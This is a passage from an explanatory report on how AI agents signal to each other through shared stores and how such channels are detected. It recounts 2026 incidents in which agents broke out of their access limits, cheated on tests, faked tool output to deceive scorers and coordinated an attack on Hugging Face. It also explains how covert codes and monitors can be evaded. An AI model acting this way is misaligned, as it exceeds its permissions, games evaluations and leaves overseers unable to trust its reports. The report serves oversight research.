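If agent 2 writes "Nobody is reviewing commits today", an outsider learns as much as agent 5 does, so the steganographic gap is zero even if all the agents then skip their tests. Anwar and colleagues found something similar in a version of their loan experiment where the summaries' tone hinted at nationality. The trained model and an untrained outsider both predicted the loan decision correctly 88% of the time when given the summaries, so there was no positive gap. PoPLi would miss agent 2's note too, because a reworded version has the same effect. Removing the note and rerunning the agents that read it would reveal its influence, and the operator could then check it against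 the rules.

**The gap can mislead when the outsider is less capable than the receiver.** Suppose a note raises agent 5's score from 60% to 90% and a weaker outsider's from 30% to 80%. The gap between their gains is 30 − 50 = −20 points, even if part of agent 5's improvement comes from a secret code. Anwar and colleagues saw negative gaps with a small outsider when they enciphered only a little of the text. A difficult but honest note could produce the opposite error. If agent 5 again gains 30 points but the outsider can't follow the note and improves only from 30% to 35%, the gap is 25 points even though the note contains no code.

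Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several outsiders of different abilities. If the gap remains with a very capable outsider, a code is more likely. But an outsider too similar to the receiver may also be able to read the code. In the backdoor experiment, outsiders based on GPT-4.1, the model that wrote the cipher, had smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider from another developer, which wouldn't share a convention learned in the original model's training.

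**A harmless convention can look like a code.** Suppose agents 2 and 5 have been calling the third stage of the parser "P3". An outsider doesn't know this, and a paraphraser might turn "P3 is done" into "the priority 3 tasks are done". Agent 5 would then act differently than it would on the original, but the outsider might not, and PoPLi would be positive. If giving the outsider a summary of the pair's earlier exchanges removes the difference, the convention came from those exchanges, and a reviewer can read them to see what "P3" means.

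A detector also needs testing on agents that know a secret plan but reject it. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a published detector that reads models' internal activity and found that it flagged 88% of agents that colluded and 85% of those that received the same instruction and refused, so it was mostly detecting the instruction. Their benchmark also includes groups that coordinate in private for an honest purpose, which are the closest equivalent to the agents using "P3".

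**A test can miss an effect that appears much later.** Agent 5 might read a signal on Monday and act on it only when the team prepares a release on Friday. A test that stops after agent 5's next commit would find nothing. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only effects that appear while the auditor is still testing.

The remedy is to let both versions keep running. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) describes this design for a conversation in which a model gives a wrong answer. The researchers put either the wrong answer or a correct one into the model's memory, and separately let either one shape the user's next question. The four resulting versions of the conversation then continue independently, which shows whether a later mistake came through the memory or the questions. For the six agents, the operator could run two copies of the project until Friday, one with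 agent 2's note and one without it. Random differences between the copies would also build up over the week, so the operator would need many copies to detect a small effect.

### The cost of rerunning agents

With Denamganaï's settings, testing each message took 46 model replies, 23 from each of two listeners. Each listener replied five times to the original message, five more times to measure chance variation, five times to the reworded message, and twice to each of four alternatives. Testing the 160 messages in the later markets took 7,360 replies.

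A market reply is short, but a coding agent may have to rerun a whole session. At $1 per session, testing one note with 46 reruns costs $46. Testing all 10,000 daily writes from the monitoring example would cost $460,000 a day, while testing a random 50 would cost $2,300. Testing for delayed effects costs even more. Following one note for 100 sessions in 40 copies of the project, 20 with the note and 20 without it, takes 4,000 sessions.

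Finding which entry influenced an action also takes many reruns. Pan and colleagues changed one memory at a time and repeated each comparison three times, so testing an agent that had read 40 notes this way would take at least 120 reruns. If only one note matters, the operator can instead remove half of the notes, see whether the behavior changes, and repeat with the half that contains the cause. This takes about six rounds for 40 notes, but it can fail if two notes only have an effect together or contain the same message.

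Pan and colleagues avoid rerunning agents during live work by training a small model on the results of earlier reruns. The model uses the agent's task, history and memories to estimate which memory is likely to cause harm. In tests on three benchmarks with three agents, it caught 48–73% of harmful memories while flagging 10% of harmless ones. Claude Opus 5, prompted with examples, caught 33–56% at the same false alarm rate.

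On the hardest benchmark, only about 4% of memories were harmful for one of the agents, GPT-5.6 Luna. At that rate, 1,000 memories would produce about 23 correct alarms and 96 false ones. That is too many false alarms to delete flagged memories automatically, but an operator could rerun the agent on the 119 flagged memories instead of all 1,000.

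## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

An operator can test a store only if it suspects that agents are using the store to communicate. In 2026, OpenAI's agents built message boards in two places that nobody had set up for that purpose. One was an internal package store, which supplied agents with software so that they didn't have to contact public download sites. The other was a public wiki.

### From one note to 70,000 messages

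OpenAI's technical report traces the board in the package store to a training run on May 12. An agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents exploring the store found similar notes and began adding their own. They already had access to the store because OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for fetching software.

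By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, relying partly on information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, but the board stayed in use.

In late June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognized that agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

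Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic made the store unavailable. The next day, responders discovered the break-in, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt store online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and the rebuilt store refused some kinds of request. According to METR, which investigated the incident with the AI safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI said that switching to the rebuilt store also erased every message on the board.

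OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. By its account, an agent first wrote to a new board at 16:01 UTC on July 8. This time, agents put their messages in folder names. METR dates the first real message on the main board to about 23:00 that day. The agent that wrote it had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create folders, and had since concluded that its task was impossible. It used a folder name to ask for ideas.

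Six hours later, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat on the test. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved make up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and the next day connected it to the breach at Hugging Face. Responders then disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

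### Ordinary permissions were enough

Any agent that could install packages could create a folder whose name other agents could see. METR believes the store's designers never meant it to keep users' activity separate. The store fell far short of noninterference because even a routine package request could change what other agents saw.

Removing the shared credential helped close the route agents had used to become administrators, but it didn't stop them from posting. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to let agents install software without letting them create entries that others could see. Private caches or a read-only shared cache would have done this.

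Either measure would have blocked this board, but agents also left messages in other parts of the store and exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages in the store during the period METR studied. Agents may have preferred it because many others already used it, so closing it could have moved the traffic elsewhere.

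### Open notes and encoded files

The agents wrote their notes largely in the open, in clipped English with underscores between the words, and METR found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people. Removing hidden codes would therefore not have stopped the notes.

A restricted schema would have worked better. If the store had accepted only the names of existing packages, it would have rejected almost all the messages. Agents could still have signaled by choosing which package to request, but much more slowly. With 1,024 packages, a 100-character message would take 80 requests.

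The same rule would have kept the files off the board. More than a million of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, mostly compressed archives, which agents split up to fit into folder names. METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them. A paraphraser can't reword a fragment of a compressed file, so it would have had to let the fragment through or destroy it.

### Working out who wrote what

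Agents chose their own names on the board, and anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

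METR had to work out who had written the messages from the agents' transcripts, which record their reasoning and actions. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the action that had created each one. They concluded from this that the agents in their roughly 1,300 transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The transcripts didn't give times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

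The investigation took three people six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in computing credits. AI agents did most of the reading, and some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled the investigators. If the store had kept a reliable log of who wrote what and when, much of this work would have been a simple search.

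### Altered transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false output from tools. METR thinks the true share is somewhat higher, because its search missed at least one known case. In one transcript, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed one word, but the agent had arranged for a different word to appear. All the cases METR found were small tests. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer they expected to read their transcripts, although METR understands that OpenAI used no such scorer.

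OpenAI, however, says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after the system had recorded it, because a transcript can accurately record what a tool returned even when an agent has made the tool return something false. METR also found no successful edits to already recorded logs up to July 13.

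The two accounts would also be compatible if graders and monitors read different logs from the ones METR received. But METR guesses that a model scoring the agents would have read transcripts like those. If monitors read the same transcripts, and OpenAI meant its statement to cover false output as well as later edits, the accounts conflict. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it was published, and neither report resolves the difference. The most likely explanation seems to be that OpenAI's statement covers only later edits.

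A hash chain wouldn't have exposed the false output, but a monitor could have found the deception by reading the rest of the transcript, which showed the steps an agent took to set up the false output. OpenAI reports that agents wrote about such plans very openly in their reasoning.

### Alerts that didn't stop the run

OpenAI staff noticed the board at least twice before the July outage, but the leaders in charge of the response in early July didn't know it existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They treated the incident as a break-in, had the flaw fixed and let the tests resume.

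The alarm on June 27 was real and responders correctly identified its source, so the base-rate problem doesn't explain the decision that day. A more accurate detector would have made little difference without a rule for what to do next.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote so openly. But OpenAI improved its ability to recognize this behavior after studying the incident, so its monitoring should do well on that incident. The report also gives no false alarm rate, which would matter a great deal with tens of thousands of agents running.

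OpenAI dates the first leak from Hugging Face's servers to 04:38 UTC on July 11. Even the claimed warning, a page sent just over a day earlier, could have arrived about 36 hours after the first write to the new board.

### An accidental reset

The July rebuild was meant to repair a compromised system and cleared the board as a side effect. Agents first wrote to a new board almost 63 hours after the new store came online, but the cyber tests were paused for much of that time. The earliest agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 on July 7, only about 19 hours before that first write.

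In the reset-interval model, a board that takes 19 hours to rebuild and is reset every 24 hours would be usable about 21% of the time. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the July agents were new runs with no record of the old board in their context.

A later episode is stronger evidence for resets. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material they found in the store's cache, where earlier agents had left it. Clearing the cache between test runs would have removed that material.

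### OpenAI's explanation and remedies

OpenAI doesn't consider communication between agents harmful in itself. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that they carried this behavior over to situations without the tool. In training, agents sometimes wrote notes in shared systems as reminders or to test the system. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they weren't the only agents there.

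OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident. Serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply during the run. Counting messages would not have revealed this, because the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant.

The company has announced many remedies. These are the ones most relevant to shared stores:

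| Remedy | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Isolate, restrict or replace services that agents share | Agents would have had fewer places to post |
| Monitor reasoning and actions wherever a model has tools | Research runs would have had monitoring that OpenAI used mainly for internal coding |
| Pause an activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | The June 27 run would probably have stopped |
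| Treat unauthorized coordination between agents as a reason to escalate | The late-May sighting might have reached senior responders |
| Train agents to resist harmful messages from unverified channels | Fewer agents might have joined the attack |

OpenAI also removed the package store from the environment where these agents ran. This reliably closes the channel, but agents still need software, and whatever supplies it could become the next shared store. The published plan doesn't mention clearing such stores on a schedule.

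### The public wiki

On September 4, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published their own report on collusion.wiki about another group of agents. They found about 18,000 posts by the agents on public websites. About 17,000 were edits to DSEWiki, a German programming wiki that had otherwise received about 20 edits in ten years. The agents used more than 3,700 names.

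The agents had to look up answers on the web in several timed rounds. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for each later one. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a shared answer could save them a lot of time. They were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but they found a way to write to it.

Willison (2026) gives the main dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents began posting links on DSEWiki on May 24. A volunteer moderator noticed on June 2 and started cleaning up. Activity jumped on June 16, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week.

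For five days, agents created about 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100, so the wiki gained about 1,500 pages. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that agents also replaced the wiki's front page with their own links nine times, and the moderator restored it each time. The edits largely stopped on June 22, but Business Today reports that the clean-up took another five weeks.

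Restoring the whole wiki from a backup made before May 24 would have been much faster than deleting pages one by one. It would also have erased little of anyone else's work, since hardly anyone else was using the site. But the agents could have filled it again as long as they had write access.

The researchers had no access to the agents' reasoning, but they had good evidence of a link to OpenAI. Many agents had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Visits from internet addresses registered to OpenAI began on June 21, the day before the edits stopped, so the researchers believe OpenAI staff found the board and intervened. If so, some people at OpenAI knew agents were coordinating through a wiki six days before others decided to let the June 27 run continue.

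OpenAI at first said it hadn't been able to review the report before publication and disputed the description of the activity as hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. The next day, it acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed what it called the "wiki incident", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It promised to publish a framework for reporting such behavior. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered the incident similar to cases of misalignment it had already disclosed, and that OpenAI argued the industry had no standard for disclosing them. The man who hosts the wiki told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't contacted him.

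Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) notes that much of it is unconfirmed. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes agents, probably OpenAI's, that wrote notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool. The foundation found no evidence that the agents used its systems to coordinate.

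### Two incidents without a comparison group

These two well-documented incidents are enough to show that large numbers of agents can find one another through stores meant for other purposes, and that they may need only seemingly harmless permissions to do so.

The two incidents don't show how often this happens. OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 that posted on the main board would be 6%, but nobody has published how many agents saw the board and ignored it. Both incidents came to light partly because they were so large and easy to read. Agents that exchanged a few bits through their choice of packages would have been much harder to find.

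The incidents also can't show how well any one defense works. In early July, OpenAI changed the store's credentials, rules and contents at the same time and then started new tests, so nobody can separate their effects. A fall in activity can also be misleading. Many of the agents on the board suddenly stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. A new defense introduced that night might have looked very effective even if it had done nothing.

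Most of the evidence about the package store also comes through OpenAI, which set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from its report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where it notes otherwise. Nolan quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who argued that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible.

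A proper comparison would run the same tests with the same models, once with a shared store and once with separate ones, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did on a small scale. In its one controlled comparison since the incident, OpenAI found that agents taking ExploitGym could be over 100 times less likely to break into its infrastructure when they had the instructions and software setup of its public products. That result concerns break-ins, and agents could post on the board without breaking in.
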